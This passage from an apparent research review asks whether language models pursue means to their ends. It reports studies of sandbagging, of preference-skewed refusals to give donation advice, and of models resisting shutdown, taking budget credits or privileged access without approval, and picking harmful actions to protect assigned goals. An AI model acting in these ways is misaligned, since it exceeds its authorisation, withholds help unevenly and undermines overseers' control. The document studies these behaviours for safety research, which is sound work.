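| Preferred prize against the standard prompt from the effort test | 48.6% (45.7–51.4) |

In the effort test, the prize was always a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, and one prompt in each pair also urged the model to do its very best. The urging reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations. On average, the essays were about 17 words longer and the incident reports about 66 words longer, and both used rarer words. A separate model that did not know which entry was which found deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent English in the translations. Preferred prizes made no reliable difference to any of these features.

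Harmful prizes made the writing worse. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where those written for a harmful prize won only 29.9% of comparisons. These figures exclude refusals to write. Zhou and Ackerman compare the effect to *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. If the models were trying not to win, they must have connected the quality of their writing with what the sponsor would fund, which makes their indifference to good prizes harder to explain. But a harmful cause in the prompt might also disrupt the writing without any intention to lose. The researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, so the test does not show that the models were acting on their own rankings.

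### Donations, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute were also concerned about sandbagging. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they argue that a model can't strategically pursue its own goals unless its preferences influence what it does. They measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. Rankings from paired choices closely matched those the models gave directly, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement).

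The researchers then asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should donate to. The models' advice matched their preferences almost exactly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When they recommended how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. This advice could matter greatly to the recipients, but it is weak evidence of means-end reasoning. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are close to the same question, and a model that thinks one recipient is better than another will favour it in both answers even if the model isn't trying to get it money.

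Refusals bear less directly on whether models act on the outcomes they say they prefer. Models often declined to advise on donations, so the researchers resubmitted each question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low. Three of them also gave different reasons, calling the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals about the least-preferred quarter of recipients and in 96–99% of refusals about the most-preferred quarter. A user who was refused advice about a low-ranked recipient would have no way of knowing that the model's preferences had made the refusal more likely.

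Test performance followed preferences much less closely. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark, and were told in the prompt that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. Two others showed no reliable relationship. The fifth tended to do worse for recipients it preferred, and also refused to answer more often when the money would go to them, which is hard to reconcile with any attempt to help them.

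Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, which were 53 general problems from the GAIA benchmark and 16 of the easier cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. To reduce computation, they used only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients, and they warn that this test could easily have missed a small effect.

Benchmarks may also be poorly suited to detecting differences in effort. Ackerman reports that even strongly urging models to do well did not raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, perhaps because models already perform as well as they can on these. Zhou and Ackerman's writing tasks avoid this problem, since such urging does improve performance on them.

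Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Training models to be helpful may produce such strong pressure to do well that preferences about donations have little influence. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are consistent enough to rank charities but too shallow to guide behavior on a task. The difference matters for safety because, if the first explanation is right, the suppressed preferences could affect behavior in a model with less helpfulness training or in ambiguous situations. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so its results apply mostly to quick responses rather than deliberate plans.

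### Whether the models neglected their ends

A model violates the instrumental principle in these experiments only if it has the prize as an end, believes better work would help it get the prize, and still does not do better work. The results could be misleading if any of these conditions fails.

The models may not have believed the scenario, and a model that takes the sponsor to be fictional has no reason to try to win for the sponsor's sake. Ackerman replies that the harmful prizes appeared in the same sort of prompt and did change the writing. Ackerman also notes that when models reasoned before answering, they seldom expressed suspicion and much more often appeared to take the scenario at face value. The second reply is more convincing, because a trained aversion to harmful material could affect a model's writing even if it thought the scenario was invented, just as an actor may dislike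 speaking a racist line. Still, a lack of stated suspicion doesn't prove belief, and Ackerman would welcome studies that look for such beliefs inside the models.

Even a model that believes the prize is real may wrongly think that its usual essay is the best it can submit. Like the woman with the petrol, it would then be mistaken about the means but not irrational. Zhou and Ackerman did not ask the models whether more effort would improve their chances. If models predicted that it would and then wrote the same essay as before, the case that they violated instrumental rationality would be considerably stronger.

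Offering models the prizes they preferred did not improve their writing over the standard prompt, but telling them to try harder easily did, as the last row of the table shows. The models could therefore have written better, which rules out the explanation that prizes had no effect because developers had already trained the models to do their best whatever the occasion.

Zhou and Ackerman found that models did not write better the more they preferred a prize, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the prizes were too small to matter. Models also wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when there was no prize. Among the 10% of pairs whose prizes were ranked furthest apart, the essay written for the preferred prize did win 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the political policies, where models seem to have written worse for policies they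 disliked and no better for policies they liked. Letting the models reason before writing did not make the prizes effective either.

A model might also ignore the prize because of its other ends. For example, it might aim to do equally good work whoever benefits, as a conscientious translator would. The prompts may have encouraged this aim by telling the model to focus solely on the topic. Such a model would satisfy the instrumental principle even if it ignored every prize, because working harder for a prize would conflict with its aim. It would be harder to explain why a model with this aim gave harmful causes worse work, although it could make an exception for serious harm.

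The remaining possibility is that the rankings are only answers to a question and the models have no corresponding ends, which brings back the attribution problem. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards this view and conclude that a disturbing ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. However, they allow that motivating desires may appear in other settings or in future models, and they did not test the most capable models of the time.

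### Choices with consequences

Other experiments tie a model's preferences more closely to its behaviour. A reader of Zhou and Ackerman's results cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models do have preferences that drive what they do. The researchers asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, they told the models to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. They stopped each model before it started work, but it had no way to know that they would. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average than the rejected one. Higher ratings also went with better performance, although the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.41.

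Ackerman replies that a model's report of how much it would like to do a task may be a prediction of how well it would do it. If a model rates coding tasks highly because it is good at coding, its ability explains both the rating and how well it does. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing the outcome.

Nahum and colleagues came closer to that design when they added motivating or discouraging sentences to otherwise identical prompts. Promising a $1,000 reward raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but such encouragements improved only some models' work. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reliably reduced its effort and performance. These results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's more than the citation suggests, because they show that a reward can affect which task a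 model picks without making it do the task better.

Wang and colleagues find strong preferences in models that had to start on whatever task they chose. The models avoided the longer version of a task more when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Developers want models to do tedious work and answer honestly, so they are unlikely to have trained these preferences in deliberately. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) similarly reports robust correlations between what models said they preferred and what they chose while moving through a virtual environment.

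These findings are evidence that stated preferences sometimes affect behaviour. They are weaker evidence about whether models take means to their ends, because a model gets a task just by choosing it. In the prize experiments, the model had to write better than it otherwise would to bring about an outcome it favoured. Convergence arguments rely on this kind of behaviour, where a model does one thing to bring about another.

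Models might also have ends that their stated preferences don't reveal. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such ends in medical decisions by asking models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The pattern of decisions shows how a model weighs its errors. For example, a model that must either diagnose a disease or rule it out, and diagnoses whenever it puts the probability above 20%, is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. These inferred weights described the models' later decisions substantially better than the weights the models reported, and none of the models reported its own weights accurately. An experiment that offers a model the outcome it says it prefers may therefore not be offering the outcome its decisions favor.

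Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested models' choices without asking about their preferences. They used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity, and took the patterns from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states of mind. A model first wrote about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. The researchers had it process the same text again, applying the steering only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven models, a pleasant pattern made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and an unpleasant one made it less likely, although the text was identical in both cases.

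This is some evidence that a model's choices can reflect more than the wording of the question. The effect was almost absent in a model trained only to predict text, and it emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit to the zone, so the model may have learned that the zone was pleasant without wanting anything for itself.

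Berg and Kaiser also gave one model a tool for adjusting its own steering. The model did not use the tool to produce the pleasant state more often than usual, but it regularly used it to remove the unpleasant one. It did this more often when the steering was stronger, and more often than it removed random patterns. Using a tool to end a state is closer to taking a means to an end than choosing between two names is, although they tested only one model this way.

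The same asymmetry appears in the writing experiments, where harmful prizes and discouragement made the work worse but attractive prizes did not reliably improve it. It may be a product of training, since developers teach models to reject harmful requests much more explicitly than they teach them to strive for good outcomes. If it holds more widely, then current models are more likely to withhold effort from what they reject than to look for extra means to what they favour. That would make them poor candidates for gathering resources on behalf of an outcome they merely rank highly, though it offers less reassurance about a model with an aversion to being switched off. (In all these experiments, the preferences are the models' own. "Whether today's violations weaken the argument" considers how far the results apply to goals that people assign.)

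## Whether model agents act on what they know

A model may ignore a prize because getting it is not one of its goals, which makes the prize experiments hard to interpret. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving a model a goal, such as earning as many points as possible, and checking whether it does what it believes would achieve that goal. They use the term *knowing-doing gap* for cases where an agent holds or states the right belief about what to do but does something else.

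The term also covers failures that don't violate the instrumental principle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model that writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes with the variables when it carries out the algorithm itself. The model can avoid these mistakes by handing the algorithm to an external interpreter, so the mistakes show a lack of skill, not irrationality.

### Choosing the wrong button

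An early study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), tested Google's Gemma 2 models on *bandit* problems. The player faces several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around an unknown average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Pressing only the button that has paid best so far is risky, because an untested button may be better. A standard method, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), scores each button by its average payment so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The player presses the button with the highest score.

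The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them. Its scores ranked the right button highest in 87% of decisions. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made the "greedy" choice, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. The greedy choice differs from the right one only when the right button is untried, so the model mostly failed by not trying something new. When the researchers had the models try every button at the start, the largest one did almost as well as UCB.

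This comes close to a violation of instrumental rationality. Once the model had written down the scores, it only had to pick the highest, and every button was equally easy to press. However, following the scores is a means to earning as much as possible, and 50 presses may be too few for that to help. With 20 buttons, the two larger models did better than UCB over that many presses, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the shortness of the game. A model that cared only about its earnings might therefore have had a reason to ignore the scores. But the researchers had told it to act on them. If following that instruction was one of its ends, the model usually pressed a different button from the one it knew would serve that end.

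Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the training strengthened the reasoning and choices that earned more. Both models moved closer to the best possible play, and the smallest one tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons. It still explored too little, but a bonus during training for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from about 50% to 70%. When trained to copy a UCB player, it did as well as UCB. The gap seems to depend partly on what a model's training has rewarded.

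*PaperGuide* (2026) later tested small models and found a more modest difference. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers pressed the right button in 50.3% of the cases where its reasoning was correct, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary model of the same size. But both models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17% of steps, so for most of the game they had no correct belief to act on.

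### Managing a supply chain

In ordinary work, an agent that has diagnosed a problem still has to decide what to do about it and how much to spend. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates the diagnosis from the response. A model manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks and tries to keep total costs low. Shipping a unit by sea costs $4 and takes three weeks, flying it in costs $15 and takes one week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Each unit in stock or in transit also costs $1 a week.

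Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The model sees only weekly indicators, such as how long ships wait for a berth. Some indicators are ambiguous. Canal traffic figures, for example, drop the same way for a false alarm as for the first week of a real closure. Every week the model places an order and writes its assessment of what is happening. A separate language model lists the problems mentioned in each assessment.

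Deb and Krishnan compare the model's costs with those of two automatic players that face exactly the same events. One ignores the symptoms and each week orders enough to bring its stock, including goods in transit, up to about 93 units. The other, the *reference policy*, sees only what the model sees. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible state of each factor, simulates about 200 possible futures, and takes whichever of a small menu of actions is cheapest on average. Earlier benchmarks let the reference player see hidden facts, so a model could fall short of it through ignorance alone. The score is

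skill = (*C*_fixed − *C*_model) / (*C*_fixed − *C*_reference),

where each *C* is a total cost. A model scores 0 if it does as well as the fixed ordering rule and 1 if it does as well as the reference policy. In one run the fixed rule spent $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay in weeks | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the fixed rule |
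|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, and the two with the worst scores noticed them slightly sooner. Yet those two did worse on average than a rule that notices nothing. (DeepSeek's average is low because of some very expensive runs, since it beat the rule in more than half of them.)

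Deb and Krishnan also report that, in runs with long port congestion, models ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem. Orders placed weeks earlier may have caused some of these shortages, so the figure does not measure how often models fail to act on what they know. Models also tended to notice the more severe problems. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the weeks when it diagnosed a problem and 19% of the weeks when it missed one.

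The written explanations show more about what went wrong. In one run, a port was congested from week 17 to week 24. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized the congestion, but in week 22, after two weeks without stock, it still ordered nothing, explaining that 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the same congestion. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It responded by fixing its freight rate for four weeks, flying in stock and ordering 80 units, although it already had 117 in transit and was selling about 20 a week. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

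Neither case is clearly a violation. Claude Sonnet 5 thought it had enough stock on the way, and its refusal to order more fits that belief. Its mistake was failing to work out how the congestion would affect its deliveries. DeepSeek responded vigorously to a real problem but misjudged how much protection was worth buying. The comparison with the reference policy was also not quite even, because the policy was calculated from the simulation's exact probabilities, while the models had only a description in words. For example, the policy took into account that port congestion could not last more than eight weeks, so late in the congestion it could treat new orders as certain to arrive after the port had cleared. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference and so treat the reference policy as a demanding standard.

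GPT-5.4 often didn't act on quality problems it had identified, but it may sometimes have been right not to. In 63% of the runs with serious quality problems, it named the problems in its explanations but never ordered an inspection. An inspection costs $40, and reworking a defective unit costs $15. Even at the worst defect rate, 6%, a batch needs about 44 units before the rework charges alone exceed the price of inspecting it, and normal demand is 20 units a week. GPT-5.4 also never locked in its freight rate in 87% of the runs with a price spike, but doing so after the spike had arrived would have locked in the high price.

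*STOCKTAKE* therefore shows, as its authors conclude, that these models fail mainly after they have diagnosed the problem. Most of that failure seems to come from misjudging what to do about it, so a model may lose a lot of money while doing exactly what it thinks best.

### Value lost by the agent's own standards

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure directly how far an agent's acts depart from its beliefs. They define the *belief-action gap* as the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best act given its own beliefs:

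R = max_a E[*g*(*s*, *a*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*\*)].

Here *a*\* is the act the agent takes, *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value to the agent of where act *a* leads from state *s*, and E averages over the states the agent thinks it might be in. Suppose an agent is 80% sure it is in the north corridor and thinks it is otherwise in the south one. Going up is worth 1 in the north corridor and 0 in the south, and going left is worth 0 in the north and 1 in the south. If the agent goes left, it can expect 0.2, whereas going up would have given it an expected 0.8, so the gap is 0.6. An agent that knew where it was could always get 1. The 0.2 difference between 1 and 0.8 comes from the agent's uncertainty about where it is, not from a failure to act on its beliefs.

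The researchers applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. They estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to read facts such as the model's position from its internal activity. They estimated its values by finding those that would make its choices most likely. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

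After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. The probes placed the model in the right square only 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8% before reasoning, and the estimated loss from its uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314.

The fall in the gap is some evidence that reasoning helps a model act on its beliefs, but the measurement has weaknesses. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's immediate choices in held-out situations, where guessing among four directions would get 25% right, so the figure of 0.467 compares the model's choices with preferences that the researchers could barely identify. The values predicted 45.2% of choices made after reasoning. Because the researchers estimated the values from the choices, a model that consistently went the wrong way would appear to want to go there. The gap is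 also positive for any agent that fails to find the best act, including one that tried and miscalculated. A model forced to answer at once has little chance to calculate, so one would expect a large gap before reasoning if miscalculation were the cause.

A few of the model's moves are harder to excuse. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked one direction but still chose to go that way. Walking into a wall achieves nothing, and recognizing this takes no arithmetic. But the model gave those answers in separate queries, so it may not have registered the wall when it chose its move. If it did, these moves violate instrumental rationality, although three selected examples don't show how common such moves are.

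The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choices. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice whenever the probability of its eventual choice had been below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preferred direction in fewer than 10% of cases. The model therefore acts on conclusions in its written reasoning, which is part of what the instrumental premise requires, but it accepts them too readily.

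An earlier study of the same model by an overlapping group, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives more encouraging evidence that the model takes the means to its ends. In 100 runs with a locked door between the model and its goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, as an agent that satisfies the necessary-means principle would. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Some of its key-fetching may therefore be habit rather than means-end reasoning, but habit alone would not explain why it collected the key every time with the door there and only occasionally without it.

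Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it believed about the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid that the probes read from the model's activity, so these look like errors of belief. The other 42% need not be failures to act on its beliefs, because the probes give only a rough picture of what the model believes. In fact, its moves matched the best route through the real grid more often than the best route through the probes' version.

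### Turning a belief into a bet

Games against an opponent show more clearly how much a model must still calculate once it knows the relevant facts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B while an opponent did the same. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer. After inferring this probability, the model needed only to compare the expected payoffs of its two actions.

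The researchers used probes to read three open models' estimates of the opponent's strategy from their internal activity, and worked out the best reply to each estimate. Playing that reply would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny improvements, so the size of the loss matters more. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random play to the best possible play, though the best reply to its own estimate would have been nearly perfect. The results were similar when the models stated their estimates in words.

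One cause was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less reliable when the best reply was B. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first. Preferring a letter serves no goal in the prompt, so it can't be a sensible reason for rejecting the better action.

Even so, this is weaker evidence of a violation than it seems. The prompt told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they could not write out the comparison. If a model never worked out that B was better, it did not ignore that conclusion, and a bias may have determined its choice instead. The results for GPT-5.4 mini fit this explanation, since its gap largely closed in games with two actions and reopened in games with three, where there is more to compare. Sobotka and colleagues leave open whether the models are bad at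 turning a good estimate into an action or only partly use the estimate when they choose.

### Knowing which tools a task needs

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the necessary-means principle. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. Some strictly required outside tools, such as a source of live data, some required none, and the rest combined both kinds of work. In one session the researchers asked a model which tools a task would need, without letting it start. In another they gave it the task and let it decide which tools, if any, to use.

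The *directional gap* is the percentage of tasks on which a model identified the right tools but did not use them correctly, minus the percentage on which it used the right tools after misidentifying them. On tasks that required tools, the gap was 42.58 points (43.87 − 1.29) for the standard version of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and 1.96 points (4.31 − 2.35) for the version trained to reason before answering.

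The directional gap is one kind of mismatch minus another, so it could be small even when a model fails often. Another measure is how often a model used the right tools when it had identified them, which is roughly the reliability *r* from the archive example. This was 55% for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 96% for the reasoning version. The standard version completed 64% of these tasks correctly, and the reasoning version 98%. The standard version appears to have often answered without using a tool that it had and believed it needed, which violates even the narrowest form of the instrumental principle.

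The standard model may still be instrumentally rational, because it may have worked out what the task needed only when someone asked. A person asked whether a trip requires a passport will say yes, but may still leave home without one because the question never came up. This is a failure to bring knowledge to mind, and the instrumental principle does not cover beliefs that an agent has yet to form. The improvement with reasoning fits this account, since a model that reasons before it acts is more likely to work out what the task needs. However, a model that always needs prompting would be unlikely to take convergent means on its own initiative.

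Reasoning did not close the gap everywhere. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 44.51 points on tasks that required tools. On mixed tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were much better than most models at identifying which tools they needed, but their tool use did not match, leaving gaps of 72.55 and 55.98 points. On tasks that needed no tools, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 33.67 points because it often used tools even when it recognized that it needed none.

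Li and colleagues count such unnecessary calls as errors, but the calls are weak evidence of irrationality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 96% of those tasks correctly. Looking up an answer the model could have given from memory takes extra time, but it may catch a mistake. Unless the model had some reason to limit its tool calls, using a tool it did not need was consistent with its goal. The mixed tasks are harder to judge because the scoring counts both a missing tool and an unnecessary one as a wrong set of tools.

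### Using less ability than the task calls for

A model can also take the right sort of means and take too little of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (E[*R*_actual] − E[*R*_random]) / (E[*R*_full] − E[*R*_random]),

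where the three terms are the expected results of the agent as it behaves, of an agent that acts at random, and of an agent that fully uses the abilities the first one has. If random choices build towers that average 15 cm, full use of a model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds towers of 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is 2/3. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them, so the measure does not penalize a lack of skill.

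Whether a model acts on what it knows is hard to test because researchers must first find out what it could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error, so it needed several to be confident of a block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building.

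Most of the eight models tested, all current in early 2025 and made by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the longer text did not explain the decline. In a task that involved building two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it "should probably" take multiple measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

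This is the closest case in these experiments to Broome's man on the windowsill. The model had accepted the goal, had stated that more measurements were needed, and could have taken each one with a single short command. It had no calculation left to do. It also stated the belief and failed to act on it in the same piece of reasoning, so it can't have overlooked what it knew.

The best defence of the model's rationality is that it had another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A model with that goal could reasonably settle for a rough estimate. If this were the whole explanation, a strong enough reason to build well should outweigh the goal of brevity. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained far below what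 it could have built. However, that prompt may have been weak compared with what training instilled, and the experiment did not measure how strongly the model favoured finishing quickly.

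## Why models sometimes take convergent means in tests

Gemini 1.5 Pro took too few measurements even after writing that it should take more, but in other tests models do what convergence arguments predict. They take resources that belong to someone else, keep a machine running past its scheduled end, or argue against their own shutdown. Such behaviour supports the instrumental premise only if the model acts this way because it expects that doing so will help it achieve another goal.

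There are three other explanations. The model may be imitating the people whose writing it learned from, since people generally try to stay alive and protect their friends. Training may have given it an aversion to shutdown or deletion for its own sake. Or it may have interpreted ambiguous instructions as calling for what it did.

These explanations imply different conditions for the behaviour to stop. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task has no reason to resist once the task is done, whereas a model with a trained aversion to shutdown should still resist. If the model misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones should be enough to stop the behaviour. Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because people also reason from ends to means, and a good imitation of them would include that reasoning.

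### Useful and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, Leonard Dung and Maksym Andriushchenko gave ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer system. In one task, a service would slow down for customers unless the model closed a gap in its team's budget. The model was authorized to scale back the team's own services and request an extension, but it could also take a shortcut by taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks included using an account with more privileges and interfering with a scheduled shutdown. A program inspected the system after each run, so the results did not depend on the models' own reports.

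Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 (66.3%), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table shows how many of the 86 occurred under each condition, out of 210 runs per condition.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
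|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, authorized route works (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules are vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, authorized route does not work | 37 |

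The most direct test of an instrumental motive compares the two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Models took it in 17 runs when it would help with the task and in one run when it would not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. If they had taken shortcuts out of habit, or because they liked acquiring credits, whether the shortcut helped should not have mattered. The models could still have been imitating people, because a human employee would also ignore a useless shortcut. But a model that imitates people by doing things only when they are useful behaves much as the instrumental premise requires.

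Models passed up the useful, permitted shortcut in 92% of runs. When the authorized route worked, they finished the task 98.9% of the time, so the shortcut could add very little. Raz's principle allows an agent with two adequate plans to choose either, so passing up the shortcut is not evidence that models neglect means to their ends.

When the authorized route did not work, the shortcut came closer to being a necessary means, and its use rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Even then, models usually left the task unfinished. When the authorized route failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, took another team's credits and explained that finance could sort out the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still 500 credits short and that a transfer would need approval. Both responses are consistent with instrumental rationality if GPT-5.5 prioritized keeping to the rules over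 finishing the task.

Raising the stakes made no difference, but the researchers raised them only in conditions where the authorized route worked, so models had no need for the shortcut however important the goal was. Raising the stakes when the authorized route was blocked would have better tested whether models make larger sacrifices for more important goals.

Three language models also audited the records of the 86 cases and found that 83 were shortcuts aimed at the task. In 78 of the 83, the tested model's own prose connected the shortcut to the task. In 74, it had tried the authorized route first, as one would expect from an agent that reasons about how to reach an end and turns to another means when one fails. It had opened the relevant policy or a similar document in 69, so ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases, although opening a document does not prove that the model understood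 it.

In a small follow-up, the researchers reran the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common, with the authorized route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers reminded them to report obstacles, and to the same number when they stated the limits explicitly or provided an approved way to report that the task could not go ahead. With the approved reporting option, 14 runs ended in an accepted report. The shortcuts evidently served to bring the task to some acceptable conclusion, since the models took them much less often when they had another way to do so.

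Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives partly explain the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Their results show models taking steps that help with their assigned task, which does not establish that a model would seek credits or keep a machine running whatever its final goal was.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

If models reason instrumentally, they should also be less willing to take a means when it does more harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote 14 goals and 18 harms, and asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They used its answers to score each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then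 paired every goal with every harm and made the model choose between doing the harm and losing the goal.

The following rule predicted its choices fairly well:

*D*ᵢⱼ ≈ α + β_G *G*ᵢ − β_H *H*ⱼ.

*D* is the log-odds that the model chooses the harm, so a positive value means it favours protecting the goal. The three remaining constants are the same for every pair. The rule explained 56% of the variation in choices that the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 23% using the goals alone and 30% using the harms alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised this only to 59%. A more important goal therefore raised *D* by roughly the same amount whatever the harm was.

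This resembles how the archive system decided what to do about its off switch, by subtracting the drawback of disobeying its operator from the expected gain. But psychologists have long used additive rules to describe human judgement, so a model that had learned to judge as people do might show the same pattern without pursuing the goal.

The model's choices carried over to its actions. The researchers inserted either the harmful answer or the refusal into the transcript, then asked the model to act by issuing a single command. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and 3% after the refusal. The model was far more consistent than many of the agents in the last section, though it had to act immediately and had no further planning to do.

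The model's choices were less stable when the form of the response changed. When 94 of the same conflicts were set in short fictional scenarios, the model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time if it described its next step in a sentence, but 73.8% of the time if it had to issue a command. The goals and harms were the same, so the 26-point difference is hard to attribute to means-end reasoning.

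Jaipersaud and Creager also placed these conflicts in a simulated mailbox. When the relevant messages were open and the prompt stated that only the harmful action would save the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out which action would save the goal, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

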